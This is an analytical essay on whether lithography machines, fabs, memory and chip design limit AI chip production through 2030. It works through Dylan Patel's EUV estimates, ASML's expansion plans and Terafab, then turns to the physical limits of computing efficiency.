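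According to Patel, memory makers responded to those losses by no longer building new fabs, which is also a large part of the reason for the present shortage. By 2024 his firm was arguing that AI would need far more memory, but prices took about a year to reflect this, and memory makers took another three to six months to start construction. The new fabs take two years to build, so they will not add much capacity before late 2027 or 2028.

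TSMC still plans carefully. It works with customers at least two to three years ahead, SemiWiki reports, and has sent teams to US data center sites to check on construction and power. Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to makers of server processors over makers of accelerators, because it expects demand for server processors to be steadier. In October Wei called demand for advanced chips extremely strong, but said the company was being prudent in its plans for 2027 because higher component prices were hurting consumer markets.

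Chipmakers face the risk of a downturn. Zavier Wong, a market analyst at the trading company eToro, warned that they would quickly feel any slowdown in spending by their largest customers, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). He said the slowdown could come from the cost of funding or from AI companies deciding to develop models more slowly. SEMI's long-range forecast is for equipment spending to fall by 6% in 2030 and recover in 2031.

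### Would more money and firmer orders help?

Customers have a strong incentive to pay for faster expansion. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs about $50 billion. The 30,000-wafer fab, which might cost $20 billion, could supply the logic chips for more than $300 billion of data centers every year, though the memory would have to come from other fabs. A non-cancelable order moves the risk of idle capacity from the fab owner to the customer, who has more to gain from the expansion.

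Customers can shorten some delays. TSMC moved the start of its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers urged it to. It later moved the start to the third quarter of that year. In the memory industry, more than a year passed between the first signs of a shortage and the start of construction. Firm long-term orders could have eliminated much of that delay.

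Customers could also pay for cleanrooms before anyone needs them. SEMI forecasts that chipmakers will spend $47.5 billion on constructing 300 mm fabs in 2026 and $149 billion on equipping them, so buildings account for only about a quarter of the total. A chipmaker with an empty cleanroom could respond to new demand in about a year if it could get the machines. Buying an existing building is even faster, which is why Micron has bought a fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips.

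TSMC is not short of money. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, twice its planned capital spending for the year. Higher wages can attract builders from other projects, but training new ones takes time, and the same is true of the specialists who make and install the machines. When every chipmaker is expanding at once, one that pays extra may mainly get its own fab built sooner by delaying another company's.

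According to Patel, Nvidia committed to TSMC capacity earlier than Google or Amazon, with orders it could not cancel, and so got a larger share of the wafers. When Google later asked for more, it was too late to add much capacity for 2026. TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% extra for that year and suggested working on 2027.

Terafab may be a better test of what money can do. Musk has talked of making a million wafers a month there, close to SEMI's estimate of the world's advanced capacity in 2026. Patel doubts that a newcomer could develop a leading process quickly, even with a finished cleanroom. TSMC already has such a process, and in October it was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, on the condition that TSMC run the plant. That could spare TSMC some of the construction work, but the fab would still need machines and trained staff.

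Early orders therefore help mainly by bringing forward the decision to build, and can do much less to speed up construction once it has begun. A large number of firm orders in late 2026 would hardly change wafer supply in 2027, but could increase it substantially by 2029 or 2030. Patel expects that by then EUV machines will be scarcer than the fab space to put them in.

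## Do lithography machines set a ceiling on AI chips by 2030?

Patel expects the supply of EUV machines to become the main limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 he estimated that all the machines in existence by 2030 could make about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. US data centers are adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026, far below that ceiling. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, Patel thinks Google and Anthropic each need about as much, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in orbit. Those four figures add up to more than 250 gigawatts a year.

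### From a gigawatt to 3.5 machines

By Patel's count, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. Each 3 nm wafer needs 20 EUV passes:

**55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes**

Adding the 5 nm and memory wafers brings his total to about 2 million passes, but he doesn't say how many passes each of those wafers needs. If a 5 nm wafer takes 15, the 5 nm wafers account for only 90,000 passes. That leaves about 810,000 for memory, or nearly five per wafer.

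Patel assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it makes

**75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = 591,000 passes**

A gigawatt therefore takes 3.4 machines, which he rounds up to 3.5. The machines last for many years, so the same 3.5 can supply another gigawatt every year.

Patel estimated that there were 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026 and expected ASML to add 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 in 2030. If ASML's annual output rises evenly between 2027 and 2030, about 700 machines will exist by the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of annual production, they could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Patel points out that some of the machines will also be needed to make chips for phones and PCs.

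Lithography machines are cheap compared with the data centers that depend on them. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, and the first gigawatt of data center capacity they supply costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of the machines would add just over 2% to that cost, so AI companies could easily pay ASML more to expand.

### Changing the inputs

A 10% change in the number of machines, their speed, AI's share of their time or the total passes per gigawatt changes the answer by about 10%. The least certain of these four therefore matters most. Each row of the table changes part of Patel's calculation and keeps the rest the same.

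| Change | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| None (before rounding) | 207 |
| AI gets half of the machines' time | 103 |
| Every machine exposes 230 wafers an hour, the rating of ASML's NXE:3800E | 635 |
| Every machine averages 47 exposures an hour around the clock, a rough estimate for 2022 | 144 |
| Machines shipped from 2026 on expose 110 wafers an hour, older ones 75 | 266 |
| A 3 nm wafer needs 25 EUV passes | 182 |
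| A 3 nm wafer needs 25 passes, and a memory wafer needs three more than now | 149 |
| Only machines shipped by the end of 2029 count | 179 |

Throughput has the widest range. The ceiling would triple if machines ran at their rated speed, but fabs don't get close to that speed because they use more light than the ratings are based on and leave machines idle some of the time to avoid queues. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is still probably too low for new machines, and he says he ignored improvements in throughput for simplicity.

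The new NXE:3800E is rated at 230 wafers an hour, or 15.7 seconds per wafer. If that rating assumes the usual dose of 30 mJ/cm², the fab needs 53 mJ/cm², and the whole 15.7 seconds grows in proportion to the dose, each wafer takes 27.7 seconds. This gives a cautious estimate of 130 wafers an hour, or 110 if the machine is idle for 15% of its available time. The true figure at that dose should be higher, because moving a wafer takes the same time at any dose. However, future chips with finer patterns may need even more light, which would lower the figure.

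Older machines are getting faster too. In a July interview about its quarterly results, ASML (2026) described strong sales of upgrades, many of them mostly software, that raise a machine's output without stopping it for long. An upgrade adds capacity sooner than a new machine does and needs no extra cleanroom space.

AI's share of the machines is the other large unknown. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts that US data centers are adding in 2026 would occupy about 70 machines, or a quarter of those in existence. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2027, but memory makers also own many EUV machines, and consumer devices still use more than half of all memory. A share of half to three quarters by 2030 seems plausible. It would approach 100% only with very high prices or much weaker sales of phones and PCs.

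The number of passes per wafer will probably rise. ASML says that the newest memory processes need more lithography, including more EUV. Because a gigawatt uses so many memory wafers, one extra pass on each adds 170,000 passes per gigawatt, three times as many as one extra pass on each 3 nm wafer would.

The number of lithography machines is the least uncertain input, because many of the machines that will be running in 2030 already exist and ASML has published plans for most of the others.

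### Why a limit in gigawatts is not a limit in computing power

EUV machines limit the number of wafers. Patel converts wafers into gigawatts using the power draw of one particular chip, so his ceiling in gigawatts depends on the chip. If a new design did the same work with the same silicon but used 20% less electricity, the chips made with the same machines would draw 20% fewer gigawatts and provide just as much computing power.

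Leading chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year. If that continues and a gigawatt of chips still takes 2 million EUV passes, 200 gigawatts of chips in 2030 will do 3.8 times as much computing as 200 gigawatts of 2026 chips. The computing power added each year would keep growing by about 40% even if the number of gigawatts added did not grow.

However, some of the improvement may require more EUV time. If the next process node gives 50% more computing per wafer but needs 25 EUV passes instead of 20, each pass yields only 20% more computing. Computing power per EUV pass is therefore a better measure of progress against this limit than computing power per watt.

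### Why ASML can't quickly double its output

An EUV machine has four main parts, each with its own supply chain. Cymer, ASML's San Diego subsidiary, makes the light source. The stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut, and the stage that moves the wafer comes from Europe. The German company Zeiss makes the optics.

Patel thinks each machine has about 18 mirrors, so ASML would have needed roughly 800 for the machines it shipped in 2025 and would need about 2,000 a year to make 110 machines annually. Each mirror has many very thin layers, and a defect in them or a small error in the mirror's curve can ruin it. These quantities are too small for mass production, so much of the work is closer to a craft. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it, and new workers need long training.

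The stages are difficult to make because errors in the moving parts add up. Most of those parts have to be accurate to less than a nanometer for each layer to land within about 3 nm of the one below. Patel says ASML's supply chain has more than ten thousand companies, counting its suppliers' suppliers. If any of them is the only possible supplier of a part, it can delay the whole machine.

In March, Patel also blamed a lack of ambition. ASML and Zeiss were preparing to go from about 60 machines a year to 100, and he thought AI companies would need a couple of hundred. ASML has since become more ambitious, but it says it still can't keep up.

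### ASML's plans

ASML shipped 44 of its standard low-NA EUV machines in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). These figures exclude its newer high-NA machines. ASML plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% in 2028. In October 2026 it told investors that even these increases would not meet demand in either year.

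| Year | Patel's forecast, March 2026 | ASML's plans, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | about 87 (interpolated) | about 110, perhaps a dozen more |
| 2029 | about 93 (interpolated) | none published |
| 2030 | a little over 100 | none published |

ASML is therefore about two years ahead of what Patel considered a very aggressive expansion. This raises the ceiling only modestly, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will be older. If ASML makes 120 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, about 785 will exist by the end of 2030 instead of 700. On Patel's other assumptions, 785 machines are enough for 224 gigawatts. If output keeps rising by 30% a year through 2030, there will be about 865 machines, enough for 247 gigawatts.

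The possible extra dozen for 2028 comes from Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026), which also reports that ASML hopes to make more machines in its existing buildings, partly by assembling them faster. By Little's law, a plant with room for 40 machines finishes 80 a year if each takes six months to build, and 96 if each takes five. In July, ASML was planning to expand without new cleanrooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

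Larger increases require new buildings. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September. Its first phase will not open until 2029. Installing a machine takes many months, and the first chips take about five more months, so machines from the new campus can add little to the supply of chips in 2030.

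ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that suppliers, including Zeiss, were not limiting output. He was talking about current plans, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Patel. Zeiss may be able to make enough mirrors for 120 machines in 2028 but not for 200.

ASML has missed a target like this before. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, written after ASML's 2022 investor day, reported a plan to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025. SemiAnalysis doubted that ASML could ship so many or that customers would want them, and ASML shipped fewer than half that number in 2025. Weak demand probably explains much of the shortfall, because shipments are rising by almost 50% in 2026 now that customers want more. If ASML and its suppliers had already prepared for 90 machines, they can meet the 2027 plan largely with capacity intended for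 2025. Increasing shipments from 85 machines to 110 in 2028 may be harder.

Demand looks firmer this time. By July, ASML had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. It now asks for down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. Some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030, but The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026) reports that ASML isn't accepting those orders yet. Dassen said he did not want to sell everything to the first customers and have nothing left for later ones. Chip equipment usually arrives 18 months to two years after it is ordered, so a chipmaker that orders at the end of 2026 will get its machine in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

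### A revised estimate for 2030

ASML's current plans imply about 660 lithography machines by the end of 2029, if it makes 115 in 2028 and 120 in 2029. If they made only AI chips, they could produce about 200 gigawatts of them a year, the same as Patel's figure. This assumes that the 385 newest machines each expose 110 wafers an hour, the older ones each expose 75, and a gigawatt of AI chips by then needs 2.5 million passes. If half to three quarters of the machines' time goes to AI chips, they could produce 100 to 150 gigawatts a year.

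Altman's gigawatt a week would then require between a third and a half of the world's AI chips. Patel calculated a share of about a quarter, which he thought quite reasonable, but he divided by all 200 gigawatts.

A ceiling of 100 to 150 gigawatts of chips in 2030 would slow the growth in yearly additions of computing power only from the recent 2.5 times a year to an average of 2.1 to 2.3. Epoch AI's sales data suggest that the industry added about 13 million H100e in 2025, if growth continued at the same pace in the fourth quarter. At 2.5 times a year, additions would reach about 1.25 billion H100e in 2030. A gigawatt of B200s provides 1.04 million H100e, and five years of 40% annual improvements would raise this to about 5.6 million. Continuing the recent trend would therefore require about 220 gigawatts of chips in 2030.

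Growth can stay this high because AI companies can still take over EUV time now used for other products. Once they have most of it, they need new machines to make more chips. Adding 120 machines a year to about 780 raises capacity by 15%. With computing per watt also rising 40% a year, yearly additions of computing power would then grow by about 60% a year instead of 150%. The shortage of machines would therefore slow growth much more after 2030 than before, unless ASML's new campus allows far higher output.

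### Earlier forecasts

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Their central estimate was that a developer could use the equivalent of about 100 million H100s for one training run in 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. They thought electricity would be a tighter limit than chips.

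Packaging capacity has since grown within that range. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose by about 70% in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2026 imply a further 36% to 67% rise. The central estimate also fits the ceiling calculated above. If yearly additions reach the low end of 560 million H100e in 2030, the world's total stock will be around 1 billion, and a developer with a tenth of it will have about 100 million. The ranking of the limits seems less certain, because by early 2026 cloud companies were telling TSMC that chips were holding them back.

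In his compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Romeo Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. On that path it would have been about 18 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's data imply about 19 million, because the stock tripled that year and the 13 million added were therefore two thirds of the total. If growth continues at 2.5 times a year, the stock will pass 100 million a month or two before Dean's date.

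Both forecasts predate ASML's announcement that it couldn't meet demand, but neither depends much on the number of EUV machines. Through 2027, fab space, memory and packaging have more effect on how many AI chips the industry can finish.

### High-NA machines

ASML's high-NA machines can print some patterns in one exposure that would take a standard EUV machine two or more. A fab that used them for its finest layers would need fewer passes per wafer. But each exposure covers half the area, so a die as large as the H100's no longer fits. The designer has to split it into smaller dies or join two exposures very precisely.

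Intel already uses high-NA machines for some of its most advanced products, according to ASML, and has exposed more than a million wafers with them. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel will use them in its 14A process in 2028. Samsung plans to start using them for memory chips in 2028 and for logic chips later. *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that Samsung and TSMC both committed to the technology in the third quarter of 2026. However, TSMC doesn't plan to use it in production until 2030 or 2031.

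TSMC makes nearly all the leading accelerators, so high-NA machines will save few passes on their logic dies by 2030. Memory, which accounts for about 40% of the passes in Patel's gigawatt example, could benefit sooner. ASML has not said how many high-NA machines it will ship, but in 2022 it aimed to be able to make 20 a year by 2027 or 2028.

### Chinese machines

Export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines, so China has a strong reason to develop its own. Patel expects China to have working machines by 2030 but not to make many. ASML had a working EUV machine in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to make the technology reliable, accurate and fast enough to mass-produce chips. If China takes as long, its machines will reach that point in the mid-2030s.

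Patel is more confident about the simpler DUV machines. He is sure that China will be able to make its own by 2030, although all of its 7 nm and 14 nm production still relies on ASML's. He suggests China might build about 100 a year, but calls that number a very rough guess. ASML makes several hundred a year, including about 130 of the advanced immersion type in 2026. Chinese DUV machines could increase the world's supply of AI chips by making more 7 nm wafers, but these provide less computing power than 3 nm wafers and use more electricity for it.

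### New light sources

A free-electron laser makes light by sending a beam of very fast electrons through a row of magnets that make it wiggle. One large laser could in principle supply EUV light to several lithography machines, replacing their tin-droplet sources. More light would allow higher doses without slowing production.

But it would do nothing about the other three main parts. Each machine would still need its stages and Zeiss's mirrors, and those mirrors would have to withstand the brighter light. No fab makes chips with such a laser yet. ASML is also making its existing kind of source more powerful, and its next machine, due in early 2027, is rated at 260 wafers an hour, up from 230. For chips made by 2030, this gradual improvement is likely to help more than a new kind of source.

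### Terafab

Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are planning Terafab, a site in Grimes County, Texas, that would eventually make masks, logic dies and memory and package the finished chips. They hope that doing all this in one place will shorten a design cycle of six to nine months to a few weeks. UDN's *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*, a Taiwanese article relaying reporting by The Information, says the Terafab team told ASML in the summer of 2026 that it might need up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030.

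At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 100 machines could make about 29 gigawatts of Rubin-type chips a year. But the order would take nearly a quarter of ASML's likely output over those four years. Unless ASML builds extra machines to fill it, other chipmakers will get fewer, and the order won't add to the world's capacity. UDN reports that ASML's forecasts include little demand from Terafab because people at ASML considered the plan too ambitious. In October, Dassen said ASML was still working out how large the opportunity was, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* (2026).

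Terafab is at an early stage. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* puts the first delivery in mid-2027 and reports that the machine may sit idle until builders finish an experimental facility. According to UDN, at least one machine has been delayed from late 2026 to early 2027. Terafab has started receiving information about Intel's 14A process, and Intel employees are helping it choose equipment. It also asked TSMC to license a process, but an agreement looks unlikely.

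Musk wants Terafab to reach volume production in the second half of 2028, a target he calls "highly aspirational" (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*). SemiAnalysis expects a volume fab between late 2029 and the middle of 2030. Since a new fab takes one to two years to reach full output, even Musk's date would leave little time for Terafab to become a large supplier by 2030.

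Terafab's long-term plans are much larger. Musk has talked about a million wafers a month, and Terafab has told toolmakers that 700,000 would be for memory and 300,000 for logic. UDN dates this to 2032, while Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* puts it later and compares the planned memory output with Samsung's entire DRAM capacity. If each logic wafer needs 20 EUV passes and each memory wafer needs five, a million wafers a month would take about 190 EUV machines, nearly twice as many as Terafab has discussed with ASML.

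Those wafers would supply enough logic for 59 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, but enough memory for only 49 gigawatts. Terafab's stated aim is 1,000 gigawatts a year, about 20 times the lower figure. Its budget so far is $16.8 billion, less than the likely cost of one ordinary fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month.

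## How much more computing can each wafer yield?

Since EUV machines limit the number of wafers, growth in computing power depends heavily on how much computing designers can get from each one. Comparisons between chips can exaggerate the gain per wafer. Nvidia's B200 does 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, but it has two dies, each about the size of the H100's single die. A wafer of B200 dies therefore does only about 25% more arithmetic than a wafer of H100 dies.

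### Smaller transistors and lower voltage

Most of the long-run improvement has come from smaller transistors. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* recounts that in 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on the chip with the lowest cost per transistor would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, the version of Moore's law that people usually quote.

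For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor *k*. An area of silicon then holds *k*² times as many transistors, and each switches *k* times as fast. The energy per switch depends on capacitance, which falls by *k*, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by *k*². The power that the area draws stays the same:

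**transistors × switches per second × energy per switch = *k*² × *k* × 1/*k*³ = 1**

With *k* at 1.4, each generation did 2.8 times as much computing on the same area and with the same power.

Dennard scaling broke down around 2006 because voltage could not fall much further. A transistor that turns on at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off. At room temperature, lowering the turn-on voltage by 60 millivolts can increase the leakage up to tenfold. With voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of *k*, so twice as many transistors at the same clock speed draw 1.4 times as much power and give off 1.4 times as much heat.

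Shrinking transistors has also taken more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues divided the chip industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate the effective number of researchers. By 2014, keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher had therefore fallen by nearly 7% a year.

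Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research nonprofit Forethought, gives the same ratio for computing per dollar. Extra research still produces large gains, but the industry has needed steady growth in research just to keep its pace.

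### From the A100 to the H100

Nvidia's A100 (2020) and H100 (2022) have dies of almost the same size, 826 and 814 mm², so the gain per chip is close to the gain per wafer. According to Nvidia (2022), the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is 6.4 times the A100's with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia attributes this to 22% more processing units, twice as much work per unit in each clock tick, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, and a doubling from the shorter number format.

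That breakdown hides the contribution of smaller transistors, because some of the extra work per unit comes from larger units. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and the A100 has 54.2 billion, according to *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*. Counting transistors first gives this split, with shares on a logarithmic scale:

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the total |
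|---|---|---|
| More transistors on the die | 1.48 | 21% |
| Faster clock | 1.30 | 14% |
| More arithmetic per transistor | 1.67 | 28% |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 2.00 | 37% |

The first gain came from TSMC's move from a 7 nm process to a 5 nm-class process, which also helped raise the clock speed. The third came mostly from specialization. Nvidia made its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply grids of numbers, twice as powerful because such multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in AI models.

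The H100 also uses more power than the A100, at 700 watts compared with 400. When both chips use the same number format, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast, so it does about 1.8 times as much computing per watt.

The last row of the table is debatable. The A100 could already multiply 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit speed. The H100 added 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of values and are easier to use for training. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents compare the two chips at 8 bits, so they don't count the new number format as an improvement.

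### Gains that run out

Switching to shorter numbers is the clearest example of a gain that designers can make only once. Epoch AI notes that AI has gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, leaving little or no room to go further. Going from 4 bits to 1 could at most quadruple the speed, and only if models still worked well at such low precision.

Specialization has a limit too. If tensor cores take up a third of a die, filling the whole die with them would at most triple the arithmetic it can do. The gain would be smaller in practice because the die also needs memory and wiring to supply the cores with data.

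Larger packages raise performance per chip but barely change the computing power each wafer yields, because each package uses more dies. They can still help, because data moves faster within a package than between packages. Running a chip at higher electrical power also increases its performance, but only as long as operators can cool it.

Transistors can still shrink, but more slowly than before. Engineers measure how fine a chip's pattern is by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one repeating line to the next. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that the industry's roadmap has delayed an 8 nm half-pitch from 2028 to 2033 and now schedules 7 nm for 2034. The finest wiring on a 3 nm chip has a half-pitch of about 11.5 nm, so shrinking everything in proportion until that wiring reaches 7 nm would make chips about 2.7 times as dense. The post leaves open whether the delay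 means that shrinking has stalled or that engineers keep finding easier improvements.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking before their key parts are 0.7 nm across, about three silicon atoms. Engineers can also fit more transistors on a wafer by building them on top of each other. Stacking finished dies doesn't increase the computing power per wafer, because each layer uses its own silicon.

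Nvidia's Rubin chip suggests that better design can still greatly increase the computing each wafer yields. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports that Rubin reaches 50 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, compared with 10 for Blackwell (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). Both chips have two large dies, and Rubin has only about 1.6 times as many transistors as the Blackwell B200. Nvidia says that each of Rubin's tensor cores does twice as much work per clock tick.

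The fivefold gain is for running models, and some of it may depend on Rubin's ability to skip numbers that are zero or close to it during part of the calculation. Rubin's memory is only 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell's. When a model generates text one piece at a time, the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so the gain may be closer to 2.8 times than to five.

### Performance per chip, watt and dollar

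The measures of progress below cover different periods and different sets of chips.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed of leading chips since 2015, including shorter numbers | 60% |
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 36% |
| Computing per watt | 30% to 40% |
| Computing per dollar, since 2023 | 49% |

The 16-bit figure comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which attributes additional gains to tensor cores and new number formats. If those gains stopped and the rest continued, chips would be 4.7 times as fast after five years instead of 10.5 times.

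Epoch AI's figures for energy efficiency don't quite agree. It reports gains of roughly 40% a year, but also a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. It credits the B200 with three times the A100's computing per watt after four years, or 32% a year. If efficiency improves by 30% a year rather than 40%, a gigawatt of chips in 2030, five years from now, would do about 30% less computing.

The dollar figure, from Epoch AI, has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It adjusts for inflation and counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, so shorter formats alone don't raise it. Computing per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell.

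Twelve quarters is a short period for measuring a trend with jumps like that, but the longer record supports it. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so performance per dollar also grew by roughly 49% a year over that period. Prices include the seller's profit, so part of any change may come from the market rather than the technology.

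### Could older plants make AI chips?

If EUV machines are scarce, companies could make AI chips on 7 nm lines, which can use DUV machines instead. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Dylan Patel, argued that this would sacrifice surprisingly little performance. With 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's B100, a Blackwell chip, is only about three times as fast as the 7 nm A100. Some of that gain comes from better design, which engineers could also use in a new 7 nm chip. He guessed that the older process might halve performance, and that TSMC's 7 nm lines could supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts of chips.

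Dylan Patel replied that peak speed at 16 bits is the wrong comparison. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit numbers, the H100 for 8-bit and Rubin for 4-bit and 6-bit. A large model also runs on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was serving its model on groups of 160 GPUs more than a year earlier.

Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes per second inside a chip, about one terabyte per second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. A 7 nm chip has less computing power than a more advanced one, so running the same model requires data to move between chips or racks more often. Patel put Blackwell's advantage over the H100's generation at about 20 times for DeepSeek's model and Kimi K2.5 when each user gets 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. The two generations' peak speeds differ by only two or three times.

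But those two generations use essentially the same manufacturing process, as Patel pointed out. The 20-fold gap therefore shows the value of better networks and memory, some of which a new 7 nm chip could also have. Patel agreed that designers could carry over some improvements and put more dies in a package, as Huawei has done, but he thought other improvements would be impossible at 7 nm. The gap is probably also smaller for work that doesn't need such fast answers.

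By a rough estimate, the proposal could add 29 million H100e a year. This assumes that TSMC could make 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, the figure Dwarkesh Patel used for illustration, and devoted all of them to A100s. At 50 usable dies per wafer, that would be 90 million chips a year. The total would be more than twice what the industry added in 2025, but only about 5% of the 560 million H100e that 100 gigawatts of chips might provide in 2030. A new design that did twice as much per wafer would raise that share to about 10%.

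Those A100s would need 72 gigawatts of data center capacity, while B200s with the same computing power would need only 28. Memory is a bigger problem, because at 80 GB each, the A100s would use enough HBM for 37.5 million B200s, which together would have more than three times the A100s' computing power. The A100s' memory would still need some EUV exposures, even if their logic dies needed none.

Older plants could be useful if logic dies were scarce while memory and electricity were plentiful, but in 2026 memory is scarce too. Patel thinks companies might still use them if they become desperate enough for more computing that they accept the higher cost and power use. Other customers already use much of the 7 nm capacity, so the extra supply would almost certainly be smaller than in this example.

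### The minimum energy to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. A box of volume *V* that contains one gas molecule can store a bit. The molecule stands for 0 if it is in the left half and for 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, a machine must bring the molecule to the left half using the same steps whichever half it started in.

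The machine removes the wall between the halves, so the molecule can move anywhere in the box. A piston then slowly pushes it into the left half. The pressure of a single molecule is *kT*/*v*, where *v* is the volume it can move in, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work is therefore

***W* = ∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v*, from *V*/2 to *V*, = *kT* ln 2**

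The molecule's own energy doesn't change at constant temperature, so all this work leaves the box as heat. The second law of thermodynamics rules out any cheaper method. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is

**1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules**

A B200 does about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and draws 1,200 watts, so each operation takes about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is some 80 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Because an operation is not the same as one erasure, this ratio does not measure how much more efficient chips could become.

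Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes several hundred logic gates, small circuits that each combine a few bits. Most gates discard information, since they have more input bits than output bits. The chip also uses energy to fetch numbers from memory and send them along wires.

Chips also need a margin against random heat. Heat flips a signal of energy *E* with a probability of roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). A chip with 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second makes about 3 × 10²⁷ switches a year. For only one expected error in that time, *E* has to be about 63*kT*, or 91 times Landauer's minimum. An ordinary chip turns this energy into heat every time a transistor switches. If an operation takes 500 such switches, it needs at least 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The B200 uses about 1,800 times as much, but this minimum leaves out the energy that wires and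 memory would still need.

Forethought's estimate is higher. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume about ten bit erasures per operation. Turning two 8-bit inputs into one 8-bit output erases eight bits, and they add a little for intermediate steps. That gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They put today's chips at about 10¹³, which leaves room for an improvement of about 3 million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. For the current kind of transistor, they cite an Epoch AI estimate of only about 200 times. They call their work a rough research note, and ten erasures is a very optimistic count for anything like a present-day circuit.

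### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation without losing any. It keeps a record of every intermediate result, copies the final answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear the record without losing information. This method, called reversible computing, takes extra steps and memory.

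The hardware also has to recover the energy in its signals. An ordinary circuit charges a wire abruptly and then discards the charge, whereas a reversible circuit charges the wire gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply. If the charging takes ten times as long, the circuit loses about a tenth as much energy.

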